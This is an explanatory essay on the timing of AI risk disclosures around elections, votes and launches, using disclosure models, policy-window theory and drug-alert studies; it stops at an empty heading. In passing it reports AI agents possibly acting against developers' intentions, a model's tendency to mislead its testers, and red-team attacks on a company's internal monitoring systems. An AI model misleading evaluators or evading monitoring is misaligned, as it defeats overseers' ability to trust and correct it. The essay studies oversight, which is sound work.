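# Releasing or withholding AI risk findings around elections, legislative votes and product launches

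## The findings, the dates and the choices

Companies, independent testing organisations and governments all produce evidence about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). Whoever holds the evidence often decides when to publish it, and that date may fall close to an election, a legislative vote, a product launch or a sale of shares. Publishing or withholding findings at such a moment can change what people decide. Either choice may also affect the source's independence from the interests it is supposed to check, and its credibility, meaning how far an audience believes its findings now and in future.

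Central banks, statistical offices and science advisers have faced this problem for decades, and some have written rules for it. In AI, though, a few companies hold much of the evidence, and outside testers can reach it only if those companies give them access.

### Three kinds of finding

A safety evaluation is a structured test of whether an AI model has abilities or tendencies that could cause harm. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, lists its pre-deployment evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol under the date 26 June 2026.

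An incident report describes harm, or a near miss, that an AI system has caused in use or in testing. METR wrote one in August 2026 about an incident involving OpenAI in which Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, was hacked. Cotra, a METR researcher, notes in the personal essay *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that METR described its methods in an appendix but did not share its prompts or code.

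In an expert risk assessment, specialists judge how likely and how severe a harm is, usually by drawing on many studies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* is a somewhat unusual example because it relies more on inside access than on published work. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR examine their most capable internal models, and METR then judged the risk that AI agents working inside those companies would act against their developers' intentions.

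Some kinds of findings leave more freedom over the release date than others. An evaluation of a model that is about to launch is soon out of date. After an incident, outsiders who know about it can see how long the findings take to appear. A general risk assessment has no natural due date, so its authors have the most freedom to choose one, and their choice is the most open to question.

### Who controls publication

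The developer of a tested model may control the release of findings that outside testers wrote. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it reports outside testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant". A system card is a developer's report on a model's capabilities, safety tests and safeguards, and it normally comes out with the model. Where outside results appear only in the system card, the developer decides how they are worded and when they are published.

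Some evaluators have obtained better terms. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's and that METR would publish its results. The company cannot veto those results, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can still remove material. For METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR had the right to disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether any finding depended significantly on the missing material.

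A right to redact gives a company less power over the release date than a veto would, but it limits what readers can check. In November 2026 the chair of a UK parliamentary committee asked Anthropic about redactions in METR's report on AI research at the company. White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, replied on 4 December that the company could not give the committee the unredacted report or the omitted information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work".

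Funders and governments can also control a release. A funder can attach conditions to its money or leave an evaluator unsure what it will tolerate. Anthropic lists independence among the things evaluators need, meaning that they should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it for money or operations. A government can keep its own test results from the public, as with the halt to reports from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal AI testing unit.

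### The dates that matter

The dates of national elections are often known long in advance, so anyone holding a finding can time its release around them, and others can suspect that they did. METR's review of the Anthropic risk report appeared on 5 November 2026, two days after the US midterm elections. A reader cannot tell from the date alone whether METR planned the gap or just finished then. AI companies issued their own warnings that September, within weeks of the same elections, and readers may similarly wonder whether the companies chose to publish before the vote.

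Legislative votes are less predictable because leaders can reschedule them at short notice, so an evaluator that decides to wait until after the vote may wait for months. Consultation deadlines, by which a public body must receive comments on a proposed rule, are usually fixed, and the body may have no formal way to consider a finding that arrives a week late.

A company sets the date of its own product launch and can move it. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that follows OpenAI's governance, quotes court testimony from Zico Kolter, chair of the company's safety committee, that the committee had twice formally requested a delay of models. On other occasions, its requests for more data also led to delays. The group adds that details of when and why are lacking. Still, the testimony is a reminder that a launch can be postponed because of a finding, although most discussion of timing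 assumes that the finding will be held back instead.

A share sale gives the seller mixed incentives. A company has to tell investors about serious risks to its business, and an unfavourable finding may lower the share price. But a finding that a model is alarmingly capable might well raise it.

### Kingdon's policy windows

The best-known explanation of why a few weeks can matter comes from John Kingdon, an American political scientist who studied health and transport policy. In a 1984 book, he described three "streams" that flow through government more or less independently. *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (Signé, 2026) summarises them. The problem stream is the recognition that a situation needs action from policymakers. In the policy stream, analysts and experts work out proposals, and the strongest are technically workable and easy to implement. The politics stream includes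 elections, pressure from interest groups and shifts in the public mood.

A policy can reach the agenda when the three streams meet during a brief "policy window", which a crisis or a change of government may open. Someone usually has to join the streams, and Kingdon called these people policy entrepreneurs. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis explain in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity* that these entrepreneurs connect the solution they prefer to a problem that is already circulating. The solution has to be ready when the window opens, because attention tends to move on before anyone can design one from scratch.

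According to a summary of Kingdon in the Commons Library, an online collection for campaigners, a policy window can close because the problem seems to have been fixed, people conclude that the effort is going nowhere, the crisis passes, a key person leaves, or no single proposal emerges. The textbook chapter *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity* reports that support for new US gun laws can jump by up to 20% after a mass shooting, but public interest generally fades within a month. Kingdon writes that those who miss a window must "bide their time" until the next one.

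On this account, a new safety evaluation adds to the problem stream, a draft bill belongs to the policy stream, and an election changes the politics stream. An alarming finding does not always open a policy window. Signé cites work by Thomas Birkland showing that even dramatic events do not do so automatically. Much depends on whether the causes and harms are clear and whether organised groups are ready to act. Signé also reports that Schiff (2024) studied the US Congress and found that public attention on social media influenced lawmakers' attention to the economic side of AI but not to its ethical side. A finding about deceptive behaviour in a model, for example, may therefore get less attention from lawmakers than its press coverage would lead an evaluator to expect.

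Later scholars split Kingdon's window in two. In the version by Nicole Herweg and colleagues that Signé describes, proposals emerge during an "agenda window" and pass or fail during a "decision window". The outcome of the second stage depends on party numbers, veto powers and bargaining. A finding that appears shortly before a vote falls in this stage, so it might sway a few undecided legislators but probably comes too late for anyone to propose a new solution.

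Signé describes another role, the "problem broker", that fits evaluators better than the entrepreneur's. Problem brokers try to get a matter seen as a public problem without proposing a remedy. An evaluator that only publishes its tests is doing roughly this. If it starts choosing publication dates to help or hurt a bill, it moves towards the entrepreneur's role, and its claim to neutrality becomes harder to defend.

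The framework has limits as a guide to action. DeLeo and colleagues found 334 articles applying it between 2014 and 2022, but they relay complaints that researchers use its vocabulary without shared definitions. Signé asks whether it yields testable hypotheses or only describes what happened. A window is much easier to recognise afterwards than to predict, so an evaluator that times the release of a finding to one is relying on an uncertain prediction.

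### Five choices

Suppose that an evaluator finishes an unfavourable finding about a company's newest model. In three weeks a legislature will vote on a bill that would require outside testing of such models, and the finding bears directly on it. The company controls the evaluator's access to its models, including the next one. The evaluator can do any of the following, and can combine some of them:

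- Release on completion. The evaluator publishes as soon as it has checked the finding, whatever else is happening. If the checks take ten days, the finding comes out eleven days before the vote, and the evaluator can reply to critics that it always works this way.
- Bring the finding forward. The evaluator publishes before the checks are complete, perhaps labelling the result preliminary, so that legislators have more time with it.
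- Hold the finding until the vote is over.
- Publish on a date fixed in advance. Under a fixed release calendar, the evaluator announces its publication dates before it knows the results. The date may fall on either side of the vote, but nobody picked it with the result in hand. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* leans this way, since METR plans such reports at intervals and does not tie them to launches.
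- Tell decision-makers privately. The evaluator briefs legislators or officials and publishes later, or never.

Briefing legislators privately looks like a compromise, and it may be the right one for dangerous technical details. But it leaves out voters. Legislators may quote only the parts that suit them, and nobody else can correct the record. An official position doesn't guarantee full information either, as White's reply to the committee illustrates.

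### Three reasons to delay

Outsiders cannot tell whether an evaluator that has not yet published is checking its work, protecting people from attack or waiting for a better moment.

Delaying publication to check the findings is the easiest kind of delay to defend. Testers often have too little time. According to TechCrunch's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*, METR was concerned in 2025 about how little time it had to test OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, and expected that more effort would have revealed higher performance. A hurried test can therefore understate a danger as well as exaggerate it. This kind of delay ends when the checks are finished, and an evaluator can say in advance what they are.

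A security delay means holding back a finding so that a weakness can be repaired before attackers learn of it. Software engineers have a settled practice for this, called coordinated vulnerability disclosure. The guide by CERT, a software security centre, explains that knowledge of a flaw helps attackers if the people running the software have no way to protect themselves. So the finder first reports the flaw privately to the vendor or a coordinator, and the vendor develops a repair out of public view. The preparations in OpenSSF's *Guide to implementing a coordinated vulnerability disclosure process for open source projects* include an "embargo list" of parties who get early notice and keep it confidential. When the embargo ends, the vendor publishes an advisory.

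Flaws receive a catalogue number, known as a CVE identifier, and Radical Notion's *What is coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD)?* explains that coordinators usually reserve the number early. Members of the public sometimes come across it before any details are out, so they know that someone is withholding information about a flaw and that publication should follow.

An embargo that lasts until a flaw is fixed suits some AI findings. In 2026 a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities, which engineers can presumably repair. But a model's tendency to mislead its testers may have no fix, so an embargo on that finding could last forever. White defended Anthropic's redactions by saying that the information was commercially sensitive and could accelerate other AI developers. That may be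 a fair reason for secrecy, but fixing a flaw would not remove it.

Strategic timing means choosing a release date for its effect on an audience or a decision, rather than because the work is ready. It includes both delay for effect and bringing a finding forward for the same purpose. The motive need not be selfish, since an evaluator might hold back a finding out of a sincere wish to stay out of politics. A rough test is whether the evaluator would have waited just as long if the result had been favourable, or if the vote had been a year away. Outsiders can rarely apply this test to a single case, but they can judge a delay more easily if the evaluator stated its reason, and the condition for ending the delay, before anyone knew the result.

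### The case for release and the case for holding

The argument for release is that legislators and voters need the finding while they can still use it. An evaluator that withholds it still helps one side, which in the example is the bill's opponents and quite possibly the company. Cotra's essay is about how much to publish and does not address election or voting dates, but it supports part of this argument. Cotra argues that outside scientists would be harmed if people lost control of AI but stand to gain far less than company employees from moving fast, so standards would probably balance safety and speed differently if outsiders could see the evidence. Publication also lets them judge whether the evaluator did its job. Evidence that appears after the vote cannot inform it, and if Kingdon is right, legislators who believe they have dealt with a problem may not return to it for a long time.

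Those who would withhold the finding reply that three weeks is too short for the company to respond and other researchers to repeat the test. If the evaluator has made a mistake, the correction may come after the vote. They also argue that the finding will look partisan, whatever the evaluator intended. Supporters of the bill will cite it, opponents will attack its source, and some of them will discount the evaluator's later findings. An evaluator that expects to publish for many years could lose more from this than it gains from one vote.

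Evaluators' need for access complicates the case for holding a finding. METR has acknowledged that its *Frontier Risk Report* relied on good relations with the companies. It offered them a "silent exit option", let them approve which non-public facts appeared, and sent them a courtesy draft a week before publication. An evaluator that surprises a company just before a vote may not get to test the next model, and the public would then know less. But if the evaluator holds its finding for fear of losing access, the company is already steering it. This is capture, meaning the control or steering of an evaluator, a public body or a rule by the interests it is meant to check.

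Evidence can test most of these claims. If late findings seldom change a vote, releasing them beforehand is much less urgent. If audiences do not trust a source less for publishing near an election, withholding a finding protects very little. If they react worse to learning that the source withheld it, the source may lose the trust it was trying to keep. It also matters how often companies have actually cut off evaluators after bad news, not just how often evaluators feared they would.

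## Models of when to disclose

Economists have studied a problem similar to the evaluator's for more than forty years, usually with company managers and investors in mind. In their models, a sender privately holds evidence, and an audience forms a belief from what the sender publishes and, in later models, from when the sender publishes it. The models help explain when an audience has good reason to be suspicious of the timing, but they don't determine what an evaluator should do three weeks before a vote.

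### Unravelling and why it fails

Suppose a company has tested an AI model for safety, everyone knows this, and the result is a score from 0 to 100 that the company cannot fake. A company with a score of 100 publishes it. Customers can then infer that any silent company scored less than 100, so a company with 99 also does better by publishing, and so on down the scale. Eventually customers take silence to mean the worst possible score. Grossman, Hart and Milgrom worked out this argument in papers of 1980 and 1981, and economists call it unravelling. If it always held, nobody could gain by withholding a finding.

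Guttman, Kremer and Skrzypacz, in *Not Only What But also When* (2011), list three conditions the argument needs: everyone knows that the sender has the information, publishing it costs nothing, and the audience can verify it. Gratton, Holden and Kolotilin, in *When to Drop a Bombshell* (2017), add that the audience must know what the sender wants it to believe. Outsiders can usually assume that a company wants its model to look safe. They are less sure what result an independent evaluator hoped for, and if they don't know, they can't tell whether its silence suggests that the model is safe or unsafe.

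Dye gave the best-known explanation of why unravelling fails in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985), which sought to explain why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts. If investors are unsure whether a manager has any information, they cannot assume the worst when that manager is silent. A manager with bad news can therefore stay silent and look the same as one with no news.

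A company can hide a finding most easily when outsiders don't know that anyone ran the test. Suppose scores are spread evenly between 0 and 100, and the audience thinks there is a 50% chance that the company has a result. The company then publishes any score above about 41 and withholds anything lower. The audience's average estimate for a silent company is also about 41, because most silent companies have nothing to publish. If the audience is 90% sure that a result exists, the cut-off falls to about 24, and at 99% it falls to about 9. Software coordinators make hiding a finding somewhat harder when they reserve a CVE identifier before publishing the details of a flaw.

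Costs can also stop unravelling, but only if they are large enough. *Random Disclosure Costs* (2026) proves that full disclosure can be an equilibrium if and only if the value of publishing covers its cost for practically every sender. On this account, an evaluator should still publish if it risks only a little awkwardness with a company, but may not if it risks losing access to the company's next model.

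### Credibility against scrutiny

Dye's argument is about whether to publish, while Gratton and colleagues consider when to publish before a deadline. Their main example is an election campaign in which an opposition group may come across damaging material about a candidate. In the AI equivalent, an author wants legislators to believe, on the day of a vote, that a model is dangerous. The finding is sound if further testing would tend to confirm that belief and unsound if testing would tend to dispel it.

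The finding becomes ready at a random time, which only the author observes. The author also knows whether the finding is sound, and can then publish it at any time before the deadline or not at all. When the finding is published, the audience first forms a belief from the date alone. Public scrutiny then runs until the deadline, so an earlier release gives the audience more time to learn whether the finding holds up. In the basic version, the audience never becomes completely certain. The author's payoff is the audience's belief at the deadline.

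Every author benefits when the audience believes a finding at its release. Publishing early leaves more time for scrutiny, which helps an author whose finding is sound and hurts one whose finding is not. An author with an unsound finding will therefore publish early only if the audience is more likely to believe findings released early.

In an equilibrium, no author can gain by changing their behaviour, given that the audience interprets dates correctly. Gratton and colleagues rule out two simple patterns. If only sound authors published on some date, the audience would fully believe anything released that day, and unsound authors would rush to publish then too. If sound and unsound authors followed the same timetable, the date would carry no information. Publishing before the deadline would then only bring an unsound author extra scrutiny, so they would stay silent. In equilibrium, therefore,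 unsound authors publish on the same dates as sound ones, but later on average, and some never publish. An early release increases the audience's belief by just enough to offset an unsound author's greater risk of exposure.

The model has many equilibria, and a standard test called divinity selects one. Under this test, the audience attributes an unexpected release to the type of author that would gain from it under the widest range of beliefs. In the selected equilibrium, sound authors publish as soon as their findings are ready, while unsound authors delay or withhold theirs.

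Gratton and colleagues also give a version with explicit rates, in which findings become ready at a rate α and scrutiny conclusively exposes unsound ones at a rate λ. If the audience gives a finding a probability m of being sound on release, and a time s remains before the deadline, that probability becomes m / (m + (1 − m)e^(−λs)) if the finding reaches the deadline unexposed. They plot one case with even odds that the finding is sound, a campaign of length 1, α = 1 and λ = 2. For these values, their equations imply that an unsound author never publishes in the first 46% of the campaign. By the deadline, about 63% of sound authors have published, compared with about 28% of unsound ones. The audience gives a finding released at the last moment a 34% chance of being sound.

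In the model, faster scrutiny makes authors whose findings are unsound wait longer and publish less often, and it leaves the audience better informed. In *Vital Signs* (2020), a newspaper-style account of the model, Holden concludes that voters have good reason to be sceptical of scandals that break just before polling day. The researchers found some support for their predictions in data on US presidential scandals and share offerings.

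### A worked example

This illustration uses invented numbers and only two dates, one well before a vote and one just before it. Each of 400 authors has one finding. Of these findings, 200 are sound and 200 are not. In each group, 100 are ready early and 100 are ready late.

Authors with sound findings publish as soon as they are ready. Of the 100 authors who have unsound findings ready early, 50 publish and 50 wait. The late findings then consist of 100 sound ones, 100 unsound ones that have only just been finished, and the 50 unsound ones that were held back. An audience that knows these proportions gives a late finding a 100/250, or 40%, chance of being sound. The early findings consist of 100 sound and 50 unsound ones, so the audience initially gives each a 67% chance.

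Scrutiny before the vote exposes half of the 50 unsound early findings. Of the 125 early findings that remain, 100 are sound, so the audience's belief in each rises to 80%. If an author publishes an unsound finding early, the audience's belief in it is equally likely to end up at 80% or zero, which averages 40%. Waiting also gives 40%, so neither choice is better for that author.

This balance corrects itself. If 60 unsound authors waited instead of 50, belief in late findings would drop to 38%. An unsound author could expect 42% from publishing early, so some would switch to early release. A sound author does better by publishing early, which leads to 80% belief, compared with 40% for publishing late.

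Now suppose a rule makes everyone publish findings on completion. Each date then has 100 sound and 100 unsound findings. Scrutiny exposes 50 of the unsound early ones, so readers assign a probability of 100/150, or two-thirds, that a remaining early finding is sound.

| Audience's belief at the vote | Authors choose the date | Everyone publishes on completion |
|---|---|---|
| Early finding that survives scrutiny | 80% | 67% |
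| Late finding | 40% | 50% |
| Average for sound authors | 60% | 58% |
| Average for unsound authors | 40% | 42% |

The rule hurts sound authors who finish early and helps those who finish late, since the audience no longer suspects that their findings were ready weeks earlier. On average, sound authors do slightly worse, because the audience loses a clue that helped it tell them from unsound ones. In return, scrutiny exposes 50 unsound findings before the vote instead of 25.

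The average belief over all 400 findings is 50% with or without the rule. Similarly, Kolb and Zhou prove in *Dynamic Disclosure with(out) Timestamps* (2026) that, in their model, the audience's average belief does not depend on the sender's strategy if the audience correctly understands that strategy. A sender whose payoff is proportional to belief therefore gains nothing on average from committing to a rule in advance.

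The example leaves out permanent withholding, which the full model allows. With that option, some unsound authors would never publish, and the audience would also have to decide how to interpret silence.

### Models in which waiting pays

In other models, a late disclosure gets a better reception than an early one. Guttman and colleagues study a manager who may learn two separate facts about a company over two periods and can publish either, both or neither. Investors can immediately verify that whatever the manager publishes is true. When the manager has published only one fact, investors wonder whether there is a second and how bad it is. Guttman and colleagues show that the final share price is higher if the manager published that one fact in the second period rather than the first.

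The reason is that when the manager publishes the first fact late, investors can rule out some cases in which the manager is hiding a second fact of middling quality. A manager who had known a reasonably good second fact from the start would already have published it. Ruling out these cases makes it less likely that the manager is hiding anything. It also raises the average of what investors think possible, because these cases were below that average.

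This does not contradict the worked example, because the two models address different doubts. The audience in Gratton and colleagues' model doubts whether the published finding is true, whereas the investors in Guttman and colleagues' model accept it and worry about what other findings exist. Both doubts can arise in AI. Readers of an evaluator's report may question the test itself, while readers of a system card may accept every figure and still wonder which tests the company left out.

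Waiting can also be worthwhile when other news is coming. *Endogenous Information Flows and the Clustering of Announcements* (Acharya, DeMarzo and Kremer, 2011) considers firms whose private information is related to public news that will arrive later, such as market conditions. In Acharya's summary, a firm cannot undo a disclosure, so publishing moderately good news today gives up the chance that the public news will lift its share price even higher. Firms may therefore all go silent before an expected announcement. If the public news is bad, a firm's own mediocre result looks better than what investors now assume, so the firm releases it. Firms have less reason to hurry after good news.

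Unfavourable announcements can cluster without anyone coordinating them. After a serious AI incident at one company, others with mildly worrying results might publish them within days, because silence would now look worse than the results. Five such announcements in a week would not show that the companies conspired, or that all five discovered a problem that week.

Kolb and Zhou study evidence that ages. In their model, a sender gets one piece of evidence at a random time about a situation that may since have changed, and wants the audience to believe that the situation is good now. If the audience can verify the date of the evidence, the sender releases good evidence immediately, since waiting cannot make it look fresher. The sender releases bad evidence only once it is old enough that admitting to it does no more damage than continued silence. If the audience cannot verify the date, a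 sender who already has a good reputation may hold back good evidence to present it later as new. Bad evidence may stay hidden for much longer, because the sender cannot prove that it is old.

AI models change quickly, so an evaluation may be out of date by the time a company publishes it. A company could publish a reassuring evaluation shortly before a vote, months after the tests, and let readers assume that it describes the current model. A company with an unfavourable evaluation could wait to publish it until a newer model has replaced the one it tested. Putting the date of the tests on the report would prevent the first tactic but not the second.

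### How well the models fit AI evaluators

An evaluator such as METR publishes repeatedly, and outsiders keep checking its work after a vote. An unsound finding released the day before the vote escapes scrutiny for only one day. If the evaluator cares about its next ten reports, it gains much less from publishing late than the sender in Gratton and colleagues' model, so its late findings deserve less suspicion. Publishing repeatedly does not entirely remove the temptation to mislead. *Dynamic Persuasion* (2026) treats credibility as something a sender builds through honesty and can later use up, and examines whether senders have an incentive to alternate between building it and using it up. An evaluator with a long honest record could do more damage with one misleading report than an unknown group could.

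Some authors may care more about the vote than about their own reputation. Because a bill either passes or fails, their payoff is no longer proportional to belief, and Gratton and colleagues show that this can overturn their result. If legislators are already convinced enough to vote as the author wants, there is an equilibrium in which neither sound nor unsound authors publish before the deadline. An unsound author who is far short of the needed support may instead publish early, because more scrutiny widens the range of possible outcomes and only an unlikely one would win the vote. Early release by a committed campaigner is therefore weaker evidence of sound work than the basic model implies.

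Other differences from the basic model matter less. Evaluators rarely know that a finding is wrong, but the main results still hold if the author has only a private indication of its quality. They also hold if the deadline is uncertain, as when leaders can reschedule a vote. Sound findings may be ready later than unsound ones because careful checks take time. Gratton and colleagues' results allow for this too, because an author whose unsound finding is ready early can still wait.

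Weak scrutiny is a more serious problem. The release date is informative in this model because early release gives people more time to check an unsound finding. If the prompts are secret, the code is unavailable and the company has redacted key passages, extra weeks of public discussion may reveal very little. Authors with unsound findings then have less to fear from publishing early, and the audience should pay less attention to the date.

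All of these models also assume that the sender picks the release date. But when outside testers' results appear only in a system card, the developer picks it. A company that dislikes a finding has a reason to delay it whether or not the finding is sound, so a late release may reflect the company's interests rather than the quality of the tests. An audience that applied the lesson of the worked example to such a case would blame the evaluator for the company's delay. The evaluator can reduce this risk by stating when it finished its work and who chose the release date.

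Ding's *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (2026) models an AI company's decision to warn about a dangerous ability in its own system. A warning helps defenders prepare. But dangerous abilities turn up more often in advanced projects, so a warning also suggests to a rival that the company has made progress, and the rival may speed up its own research. Companies with a valuable lead lose the most when a rival speeds up, so they stay silent more often. In Ding's numerical illustration, 18% of advanced companies with evidence of a hazard publish it, compared with 28% of the others, and the rival speeds up after 61% of warnings.

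In Ding's model, a larger reward for publishing raises the two reporting rates to 33% and 50%, but the rival then speeds up after every warning, and accidents become more likely than if companies could not issue warnings. With the smaller reward, adding a confidential channel to defenders reduces how often the rival speeds up, to 8% of public warnings, and makes the reduction in accident risk more than six times as large. Ding chose these parameters for illustration, and the companies in the model choose whether to warn, not when. Still, the result supports private briefing for a reason other than keeping technical details from attackers. This argument is weaker for findings that legislators and voters need, because the model covers defenders who make repairs but not people who have to vote.

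### The case for committing to a rule

If a disclosure rule does not raise average belief, an evaluator needs some other reason to adopt it. The result about averages depends on a payoff that is proportional to belief, and few real decisions have such a payoff. *Repeated Communication with Private Lying Cost* (2020) notes that experts who can commit to a disclosure policy may have more influence over decisions than experts who cannot. But once an expert has seen the evidence, keeping the commitment may no longer be in the expert's interest.

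A good reputation can only partly substitute for a binding commitment. According to earlier work that the paper cites, when the best policy involves deliberate randomness, even an infinitely patient expert gets less from reputation than from commitment. Releasing findings on completion involves no randomness, so outsiders can check each report against that rule, provided they can see when the work was finished. This is a practical reason to choose a simple rule over a subtle one.

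The best rule may treat good and bad news differently. Knoepfle and Salmi, in *Dynamic Evidence Disclosure* (2024), study people deciding when to adopt a new technology of uncertain quality. Each would like others to go first and reveal whether it works, so everyone waits too long. If a planner who wants the adopters to do as well as possible can commit to a publication policy in advance, the best one releases bad news immediately and holds good news until a fixed date. Bad news stops people from adopting a bad technology. While people are still willing to adopt without further evidence, good news only affects when they adopt, and the prospect of hearing it encourages them to wait.

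For AI, this would mean reporting incidents promptly and releasing reassuring evaluations on a schedule. Knoepfle and Salmi note that their result fits rules requiring prompt reports of fatal breakdowns. The case for scheduling good news is harder to apply to AI, because the schedule is meant to speed up adoption and the planner counts only the welfare of adopters. Faster adoption is not obviously a benefit if a risky AI system could harm people who never chose to use it. This objection does not apply to the argument for releasing bad news promptly.

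Gratton and colleagues' model also gives some support to a fixed release calendar, like those statistical offices use. They show that for any set of dates, an equilibrium exists in which sound authors publish only on those dates or after the deadline, because the audience distrusts anything released on another day. But this equilibrium fails the divinity test, because a sound author has more to gain than an unsound one from an unexpected early release, and a sensible audience should realise that. An evaluator with an urgent finding could reasonably ask to be believed off schedule, so a calendar probably needs a stated exception for such cases.

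A public rule may also protect an evaluator's independence, which these models mostly ignore. When an evaluator decides each release date case by case, a company can ask it, as a favour, to hold a finding until after a vote. That request is easier to refuse if the evaluator has publicly promised to release findings on completion, because agreeing would break the promise.

The promise is useful only if outsiders can tell whether the evaluator kept it. Announcing each evaluation when it begins would remove the uncertainty that lets managers in Dye's model withhold information, and a verifiable completion date would show how long the finished work went unpublished. The evaluator would also have to say beforehand which checks an evaluation needs to be complete, since otherwise it could delay a finding indefinitely by ordering more checks.

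## Measured effects of release dates

People pay more attention to news on some days than on others, so the date of a release can change how many people hear about it. Most models of disclosure leave this effect out, and in them the audience sees a finding as soon as it comes out. Researchers have measured the effect for drug warnings, company results, military attacks and presidential orders. None of their studies covers AI, and a drug warning is probably the closest parallel to an AI safety finding.

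### Friday drug alerts

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issues safety alerts when it learns of new side effects of drugs already on sale. Diestre, Barber and Santaló (2020), in *The Friday Effect*, examined 441 alerts from 1999 to 2016, when the FDA issued more of them on Fridays than on any other day. People shared the Friday alerts 34% less on social media. These alerts also appeared in 23% to 66% fewer news articles and were 12% to 51% less likely to get any news coverage.

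Diestre and colleagues then looked for an effect on patients, using the FDA's database of suspected side effects reported by clinicians, pharmacists, manufacturers and patients. For each alert, they counted the reports that named the drug as the main suspect, and checked how far the number had changed one, three and six months later. They compared the changes after Friday alerts with those after alerts on other days. They estimate that moving a Friday alert to another weekday would reduce all side effects by 9% to 12%, serious complications by 6% to 15% and deaths by 22% to 36%.

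Comparing each drug with itself controls for lasting differences between drugs, such as how dangerous they are. But the FDA did not pick the days at random, and the Friday alerts may have covered problems that would have attracted less interest on any day. Two other results suggest that attention matters. According to *Are Friday Drug Safety Alerts Deadly?* (2022), Awesome Capital's repost of an article from the medical news site Medscape, Friday alerts also had less effect on how much people used a drug. And the gap in side effects was smaller over longer periods, which would be expected if news of a Friday alert spread slowly.

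The database is a weak measure of harm because it includes unverified reports and, as the FDA warns, cannot establish on its own whether a drug caused an event. An alert can also change how many side effects people report without changing how many occur. Moore et al. explain that health professionals may not bother to report a well-known side effect, while publicity about a drug may prompt more reports. If the drop in reporting is the larger effect, a well-publicised midweek alert would reduce reports even if no patient was safer, and the estimates would be too high. They would be too low if publicity adds more reports than are lost.

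Ordinary fluctuations can also look like the effect of an alert. Moore et al. describe a study by Hoffman and colleagues in which reports rose by at least 1% in the short term for 21 drugs with safety alerts. The researchers found a similar trend for 25 drugs to which they had assigned a sham alert on a random date.

Drug companies that had lobbied the FDA were 49% to 56% more likely to have alerts about their products released on a Friday. About a third of these alerts came out on Fridays, while the FDA spread alerts about other companies' products more evenly over the week. Regulatory capture could produce this pattern, but Diestre and colleagues say they do not know how far the companies or the FDA were aware of the Friday effect, and they draw no conclusion about motive. The pattern also weakens the estimates of the effect on patients, because companies that lobby may differ from the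 rest in size or in the drugs they sell.

### Whether to wait for attention

Diestre thinks the FDA should hold an alert that is ready on a Friday until the following week, because the extra attention would more than make up for the delay. Charles Kohler, an FDA press officer, told Medscape that time is critical in drug safety and that the agency cannot hold on to critical information. Joseph Ross, a Yale researcher, accepts that the Friday effect is real but considers the day of an alert much less important than whether the FDA issues one at all. Safety information also reaches doctors through health records and professional guidelines, and guidelines take just as long to change whichever day the FDA releases an alert.

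An invented example shows when Diestre would be right. Suppose a drug causes 1,000 side effects in 30 days, and a well-publicised alert would reduce this to 800. If a Friday alert is less effective by the smallest amount in the study, it leaves about 879. Waiting until Monday adds three days at the old rate but still leaves only 820, which is 59 fewer. But if the well-publicised alert would reduce side effects to 400, the Friday alert leaves about 440 and the Monday alert 460. Waiting is then a mistake, because each day of delay adds more avoidable side effects.

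An AI evaluator might similarly reach more people by publishing on a Monday instead of the previous Friday, although waiting would be a mistake if somebody needed to act on the finding over the weekend. Delaying a release for this reason would be strategic timing, but a standing rule against Friday releases would have the same benefit without requiring a judgement about each result.

Diestre's argument does not extend to holding a finding until after a vote, when legislators can no longer use it.

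### Competing news

Other events can also distract an audience. US evening newscasts last about 30 minutes, so when the top three stories run long, there is less time for everything else. Economists use the term "news pressure" for the combined length of those three stories, excluding any about the subject they are studying.

Durante and Zhuravskaya (2015), in *Attack When the World Is Not Watching?*, used this measure to study the timing of attacks in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. They also listed major US political and sports events between 2001 and 2011 that were scheduled in advance, such as elections and presidential inaugurations. *Independent Media and Contemporary Military Doctrines* (Zhuravskaya, 2017) reports that Israel carried out attacks on 53.2% of the days just before these events, compared with 38.7% of other days. There were 1.51 times as many victims per day around the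 events.

The pattern held only for operations with heavy weapons, which are more likely to kill civilians and attract bad publicity. It did not hold for targeted killings, which the army considered too urgent to postpone. Durante and Zhuravskaya found no sign that the timing of Palestinian attacks followed the US news. The timing of Israel's attacks matched the news expected the next day, when reports were more likely to show funerals and interviews with relatives.

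Figures like these cannot establish motive alone. In this case, though, Moshe Ya'alon, soon to become Israel's military chief of staff, said in 2002 that the army scheduled helicopter operations after dark to make them hard to photograph.

Djourelova and Durante (2019), in *Media Attention and Strategic Timing in Politics*, applied a similar method to the 1,647 executive orders that US presidents signed between 1979 and 2016. A president can sign an executive order on any day without Congress's approval. On a typical day, the chance that the president signed at least one was about 10%. When news pressure on the following day was five minutes higher, that chance rose by 2.3 percentage points, or 23%.

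Presidents signed more executive orders just before busy news days only when their opponents controlled Congress, and mainly on subjects where the two sides had recently disagreed. The increase came before predictable news but not before earthquakes, terrorist attacks or mass shootings, which makes coincidence a less likely explanation. In a summary for VoxEU, an economics website, Djourelova and Durante add that the pattern was absent for orders the White House had announced in advance. That does not prove that advance notice prevents strategic timing, since a president who wants an order to go unnoticed would be unlikely to announce it first.

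Hiding an executive order behind other news seems to work, at least for a day or two. Djourelova and Durante estimate that five more minutes of news pressure reduced airtime for executive orders by 75%. When opponents controlled Congress, coverage of an order was correlated with a 0.7-point rise in disapproval of the president. Nyhan, in *Scandal Potential*, found that competing stories also crowd out coverage of presidential scandals. Nyhan measured this with disasters and tragedies because politicians do not choose when those happen.

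These results complicate an AI evaluator's worry about publishing close to an election. An election fills the news, so a finding released the day before may influence fewer voters than it would in a quiet week. Someone who wanted to bury a finding might even choose election week. Waiting until just after the vote is not neutral either, because coverage of the outcome may crowd the finding out.

### Friday earnings announcements

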